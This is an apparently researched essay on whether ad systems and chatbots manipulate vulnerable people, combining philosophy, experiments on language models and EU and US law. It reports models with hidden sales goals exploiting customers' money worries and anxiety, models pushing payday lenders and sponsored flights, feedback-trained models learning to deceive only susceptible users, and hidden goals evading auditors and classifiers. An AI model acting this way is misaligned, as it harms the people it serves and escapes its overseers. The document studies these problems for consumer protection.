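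But a company can find and profit from a person's weak moment while still helping them. A pharmacy might learn when a smoker who is trying to quit most wants a cigarette, and offer nicotine gum just then. Calo, quoted by Susser and colleagues, says such influence should alarm us when the company's interests diverge from the consumer's. Here they align, because the smoker and the pharmacy both want him to buy the gum.

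Shared interests do not always rule out manipulation. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who know that you want to drink less and secretly plan to put articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. You may benefit and still feel manipulated.

The most useful working definition draws on all three accounts. Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's weakness or state instead of giving reasons, usually without being noticed. The definition can include the guilt trip because manipulation only usually goes unnoticed, and it excludes the nurse and the pharmacy because they don't exploit a weakness or state. It doesn't require harm, so it can include the well-meaning friends if they exploited a weakness.

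### Lasting, passing and created vulnerability

A vulnerability makes a person less able than usual to resist or judge an offer. Some vulnerabilities are lasting, such as a gambling problem or difficulty with percentages. Susser and colleagues point out that vulnerability depends on social position as well as personal history, because poverty or discrimination can leave people more exposed. A lasting vulnerability can show up in a stored profile, which makes it easy to exploit but also lets a platform recognise the person and withhold certain ads.

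Some vulnerabilities are temporary, such as panic about an eviction, grief or tiredness after a bad night's sleep. A profile built over months may miss them completely, while the article a person is reading or the chat they are having can reveal them within seconds. Protecting people in these states requires considering their condition when the ad is shown, since the same person may be able to judge the same loan well a month later. Temporary and lasting vulnerabilities often combine. An eviction notice is distressing even for a tenant with savings, but a tenant without savings may also take the first loan she sees.

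An advertising system can also create the vulnerability it exploits. For example, a cosmetics seller might spend a week showing someone close-up pictures of bad skin and then offer a cream. Each picture might look unobjectionable on its own, so an auditor would have to examine the whole sequence. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommendation system cannot addict a user in one step, but could gradually change the user to increase engagement if it optimises over many steps. Each change can also make the next one easier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that undermining people's confidence in themselves may leave them more open to further manipulation.

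### Five ads and the facts that matter

The accounts agree about some uses of context but not others. The table applies the accounts to five ads, each of which uses context to find people who are likely to respond.

| Ad and place | Hidden influence | Subverts reason | Exploits a lapse for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train service beside a congested road | No | No | No |
| Hiking gear beside an article on stress | Slightly | Only if the reader's mood makes the sale | Hardly |
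| Costly loan beside an article on eviction | Probably | If panic hides the cost | If the loan leaves borrowers worse off |
| Diet product after a confession of self-disgust | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Helpline after the same confession | No, if it is what it seems | No | No |

The train ad comes from Häglund and Björklund, who describe a billboard that promotes the train to drivers stuck in traffic they could avoid by taking it. The drivers can see the traffic and why the ad is there. Their irritation may make the train look better than it is, but the delay is also a real reason to consider it. If the train were just as slow and the billboard implied otherwise, the ad would be deceptive.

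In the hiking case, readers are unlikely to guess that their stress influenced the choice of ad. But a walk may well help them, and they can probably return the boots. Using their stress would become manipulative if the seller charged stressed readers more, or if the system kept showing them alarming articles because worried people buy more boots.

The loan is harder to judge because both need and panic lead people to take it. Suppose it is $1,000 for a month, with a $300 charge. A tenant whose wages arrive next week might save her home with it. A tenant who has just lost her job would owe $1,300 in a month and still have no money for rent.

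The lender could find out how much of its business depends on panic by putting the $300 charge in the headline. In the earlier illustration, ads beside eviction articles brought in 15 sales from a $90 budget. If sales stayed at about 15 after the change, most borrowers were probably accepting a price they understood. If sales fell to five, most of the original sales had probably depended on people overlooking the cost. A tenant who understands the price and borrows because she has no alternative may still be exploited, which is a different wrong from manipulation.

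For the diet product, suppose a woman tells a chatbot "I can't stand the sight of myself" and an ad for slimming tablets appears below the reply. This case is hypothetical too, because OpenAI's rules on sensitive topics should keep such an ad out of ChatGPT if its software recognises the topic. The ad treats her feeling about herself as a fact about her weight, and suggests that buying something will make the feeling go away. She may not be overweight, and she may have an eating disorder. She was also asking the chatbot for help, and the ad uses her request to sell her something. If she had instead asked which slimming tablets have good evidence behind them, the same ad could be ordinary information.

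A rule against ever acting on people's distress would be a mistake, because it would also rule out the helpline, which uses the same confession at the same moment. The helpline responds to the distress itself, she can see why it appeared, and nobody profits if she calls against her interests. If the number belonged to a clinic's sales team, the ad would be deceptive.

Manipulation can also have a good purpose. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong. In their experiment, some chatbots had harmful hidden aims and others had hidden aims meant to benefit people. A chatbot that secretly used a user's guilt to get her to call the helpline would be manipulating her, though this might be justified in an emergency. Shen and colleagues add that vulnerability, an imbalance of power and the difficulty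 of reversing the action can make an otherwise acceptable nudge wrong. These factors count against the loan much more than against the boots.

### Manipulation by a system without intentions

In the eviction example, nobody at the lender chose the pairing. The system found it through trial and error. Carroll and colleagues discuss incentive, intent, covertness and harm as possible parts of a definition of AI manipulation, without settling on one. Their criteria can support an argument that the system manipulates readers:

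1. **Incentive:** The system scores better when the ad changes what readers do.
2. **Intent:** It places the ad there because of the effect on sales, and not by chance.
3. **Covertness:** Readers do not know how it is trying to influence them.
4. **Harm:** Some readers end up worse off than they would have been without the ad.
5. **Sufficiency:** Influence that meets these four conditions is manipulation, even if the system has no conscious aims.

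Incentive is the easiest premise to establish. According to Carroll and colleagues, a system has an incentive to influence something if doing so can improve its own score. Here the ad affects whether the reader borrows, and each loan is a sale that raises the score. The system has no incentive to frighten readers, because they were already frightened when it bid to show them the ad. A system that optimised over several weeks might have an incentive to frighten them too.

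Carroll and colleagues judge intent by whether one can understand the system as following "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". They say this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. When the system first tried the ad beside eviction articles, it was exploring, so any harm was accidental. The placement became systematic once the system had raised its bid because of the sales there, and it would lower the bid again if readers stopped borrowing.

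This shows at most that the system aims at sales, not that it aims to exploit panic. Hal Ashton's stricter definition, which Carroll and colleagues cite, requires a system to foresee the result and be able to observe it. The bidding software can count loans, but it has no data on which borrowers panicked.

The argument therefore works better with a weaker condition. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a person can manipulate by aiming at a result while being reckless about the means. Klenk similarly defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the other person. A system that counts only sales fits this description by design, because a loan taken out in panic and a carefully considered one both add one to the total. One could object that only something capable of care can be careless. Susser and colleagues would also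 reject the conclusion, because they count influence as manipulation only if somebody intended it to be hidden.

Covertness is a matter of degree. Readers know they are looking at an ad, but probably not that the system bid five times as much to show it because readers of such articles borrow more often. Even the lender might not know this. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to how much a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert.

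Whether the ad harms a borrower depends on what would have happened without it. One borrower would have lost her home, while another would have borrowed from her sister without interest. The ad harms only the second. The argument that the practice is manipulative can still hold, because Susser and colleagues recommend judging the practice instead of each case. They ask whether a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. Showing a costly loan to frightened people, and measuring only how many accept it, seems to meet that test.

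### Whether only the company manipulates

One objection is that software is a tool, so only the advertiser or the platform can manipulate anyone. This is right about who is to blame. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible no matter how unpredictable their systems become, and nobody proposes to hold a bidding model morally accountable.

But if manipulation requires a person who meant to exploit the tenant, then perhaps nobody manipulated her, even though she received the same ad at the same moment, and with the same effect, as if a cynical marketer had planned it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes ways around this. One can attribute an intention to the system based on what its designers wanted, what the product is for, or what effects were foreseeable. The lender wanted to sell to whoever would buy, and could have foreseen that some buyers would be desperate.

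Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, go further and define manipulative chatbot behaviour by its effect on users, whether the developer intended the behaviour or it emerged in training. The 34 people in their study differed on whether companies, the model or users themselves were responsible.

We can call the system's behaviour manipulative and still blame only people, just as an engineer can call a bridge dangerous without blaming the bridge. The description also gives the company something to act on. Once the lender sees that one group of articles sells five times as many loans and reads a few of them, it can no longer say that it didn't know. If it then keeps the placement, it is being careless, though whether it is legally responsible is a separate question.

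### Whether all advertising would count

The other objection is that these criteria condemn advertising as a whole. Nearly every ad tries to change what people do, and many use music, attractive faces or the hope of being admired. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire". The philosopher Robert Arrington replied that it very rarely manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips collected much evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power.

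Defining manipulation as all intentional influence would be too broad because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, it would include software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn. The argument about the loan applies only when all the conditions are met at once, and most ads fail at least one. The train billboard is not covert. A toothpaste jingle may work without giving reasons, but its listeners know what it is for, and buying the wrong toothpaste does them little harm.

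Some ordinary advertising will still count as manipulation. Susser and colleagues include ads that imitate news articles, because readers judge them as news. They also object to marketers who pay celebrities to appear with products in order to quietly link those products to people's fantasies. Anyone who finds that too strict can follow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who treats manipulation as a matter of degree. Cohen considers an influence more clearly manipulative the more it exploits vulnerabilities, conceals how it works and has effects the person doesn't want. The celebrity endorsement would then be a mild case, and the slimming tablets would be close to the extreme.

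## Evidence on whether optimised advertising exploits vulnerability

The loan beside the eviction article and the slimming tablets in the chatbot are hypothetical examples. No single kind of evidence can establish whether real advertising systems exploit people in such states. A company's documents can reveal what it offered advertisers or knew about its own system, and experiments can show how language models behave when given a sales goal. Only measurements of deployed systems can show what happens to real customers, and very few exist.

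It also matters whether anyone told the system to exploit people. A lender could instruct a chatbot to press loans on anyone who sounds desperate, whereas the bidding software in the eviction example had no such instruction and learned the pattern from its own sales data. Häglund and Björklund warned about software that learns, but most of the strong evidence comes from models that someone instructed to sell.

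### Facebook's teenagers and Meta's scam ads

In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported that a Facebook document described reaching teenagers who felt "worthless". Facebook replied that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and that nobody had used it to target ads. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, contradicted this in her 2025 memoir, *Careless People*. She wrote that the company had worked on such targeting, including showing beauty ads to girls who had just deleted a selfie. Meta dismissed the book as a mix of old claims and false accusations about its executives.

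Outsiders cannot tell whether Wynn-Williams is right without Meta's internal records. Even if she is, people at the company chose to target users at vulnerable moments, so the case is little evidence of what an optimising system does when nobody makes that choice.

Later internal Meta documents on fraud are more relevant to learning. Reuters reported on them in an article of 6 November 2025, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints. According to the documents, people who click on a scam ad tend to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match ads to people's interests. The system treats every click as interest, whether the person was curious, clicked by accident or was fooled by the scam.

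One document estimated that Meta's platforms showed 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, and another put the yearly revenue from them at about $7 billion. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The remark about people who click is strong evidence that Meta knew of the pattern, but there are no public figures for how many more scam ads these people saw or how many of them lost money.

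Meta's response to suspected fraud could even concentrate scam ads on people who have clicked on them before. The company bans an advertiser only if its software is at least 95% certain of fraud, and charges other suspected advertisers more to win an auction. Suppose a scammer bids $2 per click, and the system predicts a click rate of 1% for most people and 3% for past clickers. Each showing of the ad is worth 2 cents for most people and 6 cents for past clickers, so it beats a rival ad worth 1.5 cents for everyone. If the penalty halves the scam ad's values to 1 cent and 3 cents, it wins only for past clickers.

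Stone said that tests of the penalty showed fewer scam reports. That result is also consistent with this example, because fewer people would see the ad. There are no published figures on who received the scam ads that still won.

### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, put 15 language models in the role of a company's customer assistant. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to take a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. They asked each model 20 times which option it would choose, and kept the decisions on which it was consistent. They then gave the model an instruction, hidden from the customer, to get the customer to take the option it had not chosen, so any push towards that option went against the model's own advice.

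The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. In some pairs, one customer wrote "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and the other wrote that money was not an issue. Other pairs varied whether the customer was anxious, knew little about the subject, or had nobody to talk to. Two further language models judged whether each of the 619,600 replies pushed the company's option and whether it used the customer's situation to persuade them. On a sample where two human annotators agreed, the models' combined judgement matched theirs 96% of the time.

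A model can also use a customer's statement that "money is not an issue" to push a sale, so Jiang and colleagues subtracted the sales goal's effect on these customers from its effect on customers who are short of money. Suppose the sales goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 2% to 20% for customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 10% for customers who are not. The increases are 18 and 8 percentage points, so the extra exploitation of financial strain is 10 points. The table gives the actual results for the nine open-source models.

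| Instruction to the assistant | Replies that pushed the company's option | Extra exploitation of anxiety | Extra exploitation of money worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales goal | 13.9% | n/a | n/a |
| Sales goal | 54.1% | 6.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Sales goal, kept hidden behind neutral advice | 26.2% | 0.4 points (not significant) | 10.2 points |
| Sales goal described as approved company policy | 62.5% | 6.4 points | 12.4 points |
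| Sales goal with points for success | 69.3% | 11.6 points | 15.8 points |

Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's option and 12 used the customer's anxiety or money worries to do it. Anxiety had the larger effect when the company wanted to sell something more expensive or faster, raising exploitation by 14.5 points, compared with 5.7 for money worries. Money worries had the larger effect when the company wanted the customer to skip a protective step, raising exploitation by 12.7 points, compared with 1.7 for anxiety. In a reply to a waiter who was short of money, one Gemini model described the last six days of an antibiotic course as mostly "an expensive precaution".

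The models did not exploit every weakness. They used a customer's lack of knowledge less than a customer's knowledge, and whether the customer had nobody to talk to made no difference. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini did push it, but was more likely to use a customer's comfortable finances than money worries. A sales goal therefore does not have to lead to exploitation, and developers can probably prevent much of it.

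Most of the instructions mentioned the sale but not distress, so the models used the tactic without being told to. The version with points also told them to consider what the customer "believes, wants and fears", which may explain its larger effects. But none of the models learned from sales during the experiment. The customers were also fictional and sent one message each, so the results do not show how many real people would give up the refund.

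An auditor who saw only the conversation could detect some exploitative sales pushes. A trained classifier distinguished them from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy using only the reply, and 83% using the customer's message as well, compared with 50% for guessing. Similar classifiers could usually identify whether a push came from the company's instructions, but they became unreliable when the company instructed the model to hide its goal. Two human annotators also struggled with hidden goals, and were right only 56% and 66% of the time.

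### Sponsored flights and payday loans

A weaker instruction is enough to change a model's advice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the role of a travel site's assistant and encouraged, but did not require, them to favour sponsoring airlines. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

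Poorer customers fared better here: on average, the models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight to 48.6% of customers who seemed poor and 64.1% of those who seemed well off. This does not necessarily mean that the models were protecting the poor. When a customer could afford only the cheap flight, the models recommended the expensive one less often, 21.4% of the time, because many of them inferred that an unaffordable flight was unlikely to sell. When the customer could afford neither flight, the rate rose to 31.5%, although buying either would have put them in debt.

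In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended sponsored lenders 71% of the time, although their loans would probably harm the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with older OpenAI models and newer open models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender or a payday loan, even as a warning, but a check of 30 replies suggested that few were warnings.

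Every user in the payday loan test was in distress, so the test could not show whether distress made the models more likely to promote the lenders. The models had instructions to promote them and might have named them to any user. The test does show that users' distress did not stop the models from promoting the lenders, which is concerning in itself.

Users looking for flights could easily defend themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table first, which cut the ten open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. Maier and colleagues do not think informed users or price-comparison sites would solve the loan problem, and a tenant with a hearing on Friday may not think to ask for a table.

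### Whether people notice, and whether it works

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers. Their 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. People struggled to notice the ads and rated replies with unlabelled ads higher. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less.

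In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue and recorded their choices. A random fifth of the titles were sponsored, so chance alone would lead about 20% of people to a sponsored book. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

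| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing the sponsored books first made no clear difference to how often people chose them, but telling the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled that rate compared with search. ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers, so they are more like the listing. An agent that an advertiser pays for, like those OpenAI began testing in September 2026, could be more like the persuasive chatbot. The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by less than 6 points, a difference that was not statistically significant,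 so a label may offer little protection when the chatbot itself promotes the product.

The participants were ordinary readers choosing a book, and the chatbot did not try to detect when they were vulnerable. Most people who had decided to keep their book instead of taking $1 still kept it after learning about the promotion. The experiment shows how strongly a chatbot can influence what people buy, but not whether it influences vulnerable people more than others.

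Language models can also write the ads. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) first asked 400 people to choose between ads by a language model and ads by human experts, written for readers high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low. People chose the model's ads 51.1% of the time, which is no clear difference. In a second study, of 800 people, the ads used general appeals, such as to authority or to what everyone else is buying, and people preferred the model's ads 59.1% of the time.

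Both studies compared a model with human writers and measured preferences rather than sales, so they do not show that an ad aimed at anxious people sells more than an ordinary one. They do suggest that an advertiser could now write a separate ad for every state of mind at almost no cost.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence against the fear of covert manipulation comes from a study of political persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot began to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued briefly, and only when the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for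 the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

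Rarity does not explain everything, because even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A passing remark may be too weak to persuade. In the book experiment, too, the chatbot that hid its persuasion sold fewer sponsored books than the one that did not, so concealment seems to make persuasion less effective.

Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely than those with an unmodified chatbot to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that secretly used its assistant to sell products could lose customers in the same way.

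This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily change anyone's mind without their noticing, but it is less reassuring about advertising, because Velez and colleagues measured an average over everyone and an advertiser can profit from very few people. In the eviction example, the sale rate beside the articles was 0.5% instead of 0.1%. That is five times as many loans, but the difference of 0.4 percentage points is far too small for Velez and colleagues' experiment to detect.

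An advertising system can also show an ad when the user is likely to be receptive. The political chatbot raised the same topic with everybody, whether or not they cared about it. An ad auction has thousands of advertisers, so a lender's ad can appear when the user has just asked how to pay the rent. That situation is more like the book experiment, where people had come to choose a product.

### Exploitation that a system learned

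The clearest demonstration that a system can learn to exploit vulnerability comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), which used simulated users. Language models trained on feedback from these users, such as a thumbs-up, reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned without instruction to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

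A calculation with invented figures shows how training can reward manipulation even when only 2% of users are susceptible to it. Suppose an honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of all users, while a manipulative one gets it from 90% of susceptible users and 20% of the rest. Manipulating everyone would cut approval from 60% to about 21%, but manipulating only the susceptible 2% would raise it to 60.6%. Training rewards that gain, and a developer who watched only the average would probably never notice it.

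The bidding system in the eviction example has a similar incentive, except that it is rewarded for sales instead of approval. It can raise its score by treating a small group differently if something in the data identifies that group. The analogy is limited because the researchers programmed the simulated users' responses, and real borrowers may be warier.

In a milder case involving a real product, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The case did not involve advertising or target vulnerable people, but it shows that optimising for users' reactions can change a deployed model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend.

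Much of the later research has returned to studying instructed models. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Sabour and others, in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. If approval ratings do not reflect this kind of harm, a system that learns from them will not correct it.

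Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, suggest that if a company trains its model on users' reactions to sponsored answers, the model may keep favouring the sponsors' products after the sponsorship has ended. They present this as a risk but did not test it.

### The link that nobody has observed

Some field evidence shows that deployed systems adjust ads to what a user seems to want. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) studied ads that reach AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to use outside tools. Such ads are still rare, with evidence of them on 579 of 101,363 servers. The researchers sent 171 ad-returning tools the same query repeatedly, then changed its topic or its intent, for example by asking to buy something instead of asking about it.

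Repeated queries returned almost identical ads, with an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the intent changed. But an ordinary product search would also return different results for different queries, even if it learned nothing from sales. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label. None of the queries came from a person in trouble.

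Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT keeps its ads separate from its answers. The browser-extension study of Facebook could not establish whether the system had learned to show older people more clickbait because they were more susceptible to it.

No public study has observed a deployed advertising system bidding more to reach people because their distress, debt or confusion made them more likely to buy. Meta's documents on scam ads are the closest evidence, since they describe a system that responds to earlier clicks. But a click on a scam ad is only a rough sign of vulnerability, and the documents do not distinguish people who were fooled from people who were curious.

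Outside researchers could look for this step by combining two existing methods. They could set up pairs of chatbot accounts whose messages differ in one sentence, as in the customer-assistant experiment, and record the ads each account receives over the first weeks of a new campaign. If both accounts received a lender's ad equally often at first, but the account whose messages mentioned money worries received it more and more as sales came in, learning would be the likely explanation. The researchers would need to rule out a change in the lender's settings, most easily by running the campaign themselves with a harmless product such as a budgeting app.

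A platform could do this much faster from its own records, by checking whether its bids rose most in contexts that suggest distress. Neither test would establish harm. That would require finding out what happened to the people who bought, which the advertising system normally does not record.

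## Rules against manipulative advertising and who must answer for breaches

Legislators wrote much of advertising law with deliberate choices in mind, such as a company printing false claims or designing confusing menus. Nobody at the lender chose to advertise beside articles about eviction; its system learned to do so from sales figures. Some of the rules can still apply to such a system, because they require a regulator to prove only how the practice affects people, not what the company intended.

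### European rules

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok, and the AI Act bans a few uses of artificial intelligence. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers almost everything a business does to sell to consumers. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace that directive with a regulation that keeps its substance and adds rules for online selling.

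| Rule | What it forbids | What a regulator must prove | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | The design distorts free and informed choice | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 26 and 28 | Ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, or on profiling of minors | Profiling took place, and it used sensitive data or the platform was reasonably certain that the user was a minor | In force |
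| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The technique impaired an informed decision and made significant harm likely | In force |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | The system distorted behaviour and made significant harm likely | In force |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair selling | For the general ban, the trader fell short of professional diligence and was likely to distort consumers' decisions | In force |
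| Digital Fairness Act | The same practices, plus manipulative interfaces run by any trader and some profiled ads | Varies by article | Proposal |

Article 25 does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers, and these include most advertising to consumers. Where it does apply, it looks well suited to conduct that a system has learned, because it is aimed at designs that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect" (Council of the EU, 2022).

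The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports, and a breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. Both bans cover systems that distort behaviour, whether that is their objective or only their effect. The word "purposefully" makes the ban on manipulative techniques harder to apply to a system that nobody told to manipulate. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulation from its training data or from feedback without its provider intending it, but the guidelines are non-binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes.

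Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act may suit self-optimising systems best. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services create serious risks, including risks to consumer protection and mental wellbeing, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover the systems that select and present ads, so platforms have to look for harmful patterns before anyone complains. However, the European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concluded that the Act had failed to make it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work.

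### The loan ad that used only the page

Suppose the loan ad appears on a newspaper's website, and the system chose it from the article's text alone. The Digital Services Act's advertising rules do not apply, because a newspaper that publishes its own articles is not an online platform. If the ad appeared beside the same article on Facebook, the Act would apply, but its bans would still not cover the ad, because they are limited to ads based on profiling. European data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their economic situation or behaviour, and a system that analysed only the article has not evaluated the reader.

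Profiling would not necessarily make the ad illegal either. Inferring debt from an adult's browsing history would be profiling, but the ban for adults covers only special categories of data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and debt is not one of them. Facebook would generally need the person's consent to use the data this way, but could then show the loan ad. If it inferred depression instead, the ban would apply because that is health data.

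The Digital Fairness Act would leave this gap open. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would extend the existing bans on profiled ads from online platforms to other traders, but would still cover only ads that involve profiling. The Commission's 2025 consultation mentioned ads that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerability, but Article 12 does not include that ban.

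*Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026) criticises the proposal for leaving most personalised advertising legal. It recommends a common remedy, which is to use contextual ads instead, such as ads for sports goods in a fitness app. This would reduce surveillance but would not help with the loan ad beside the eviction article, because that ad is also contextual.

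The 2005 directive is more promising because it does not depend on profiling. Under its general ban, a regulator normally assesses a practice by its effect on the average consumer it reaches. In the earlier illustration, few readers were facing eviction and hardly any took the loan, so the average reader was barely affected. A regulator would do better to rely on the directive's test for vulnerable groups, which measures a practice's effect on an identifiable group whose vulnerability the trader could have foreseen. However, the text mentions only infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability.

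The proposed Act would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a clarification of how authorities already interpreted the law. Even if it only clarifies the law, an explicit reference to misfortune would make the eviction case much easier to argue.

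The regulator would also need evidence that the ad distorted people's decisions. The test described earlier could provide it, if sales fell after the lender put its $300 charge in the headline. The directive's rules on aggressive selling are less useful. Under them, exploiting a misfortune is relevant only if the trader is aware of it, and a lender that sees only a numbered cluster of articles can say it was unaware.

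The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability may fit even better, since it mentions people's economic situation. One example in the Commission's guidelines is an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble with predatory financial products. Under the guidelines, temporary conditions such as over-indebtedness can count, but loneliness, which anyone may experience, does not. A regulator would still have to show significant harm, and a tenant whose wages arrive next week may be better off with the loan.

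### Protection without more surveillance

A company may have to learn who is vulnerable before it can treat vulnerable people differently. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), published by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate funding, objected to the planned rules on these grounds, warning of "real privacy costs", and also called them redundant. The Commission's draft tries to avoid the problem by applying its limits on personalised prices for vulnerable people and on profiled ads for minors only when the trader knows the person's status "with reasonable certainty". It doesn't require traders to collect more data to find out.

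That protects privacy but rewards companies for not knowing that people are vulnerable. A self-optimising system can raise its bids for people in trouble without labelling them as vulnerable, so the company may never have the knowledge the rule requires.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that vulnerability often depends on the situation. Rules based on the context in which an ad appears would therefore be better than rules based on who sees it. A platform could check whether bids for loan ads rise sharply beside content about eviction, and limit those bids, without identifying any reader. Such limits would also stop some ads that people would have welcomed, so they would work best for a short list of risky products.

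### Whether a conversation is context or a profile

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) argues that using data people volunteer can count as profiling, for example when a tenant tells a chatbot that she owes two months' rent. Some lawyers disagree, but the paper points out that the legal definition concerns what a company does with data, not how it obtained it. It also notes that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, takes the same view.

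Their reading is more convincing, and it means one conversation can be used both as context and for profiling. If the software only matches the topic of eviction to an ad for a housing charity, it treats the message much as it would an article. If it uses her messages to predict how likely she is to click, it is predicting the behaviour of an identifiable person. ChatGPT's ad system factors in likely engagement, so it probably does some profiling even when a user has turned personalisation off.

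But calling it profiling would not protect the tenant from the loan ad, because rent arrears are not legally sensitive data. She would gain some rights, including the right to object to the use of her data for marketing. A person who mentions an eating disorder has revealed health data and would have stronger protection. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly also counts as sensitive.

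It is also uncertain whether the Digital Services Act's advertising rules apply to a chatbot. The rules cover online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' content and spread it to the public, and a private chat is not public. Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act would avoid this problem by covering traders generally.

### Unfairness, deception and chatbot ads in the United States

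The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. An assistant that presents a paid recommendation as neutral advice could meet this test, as could a loan ad that hides the loan's charge. Placing an honest ad beside an article about eviction does not make it deceptive.

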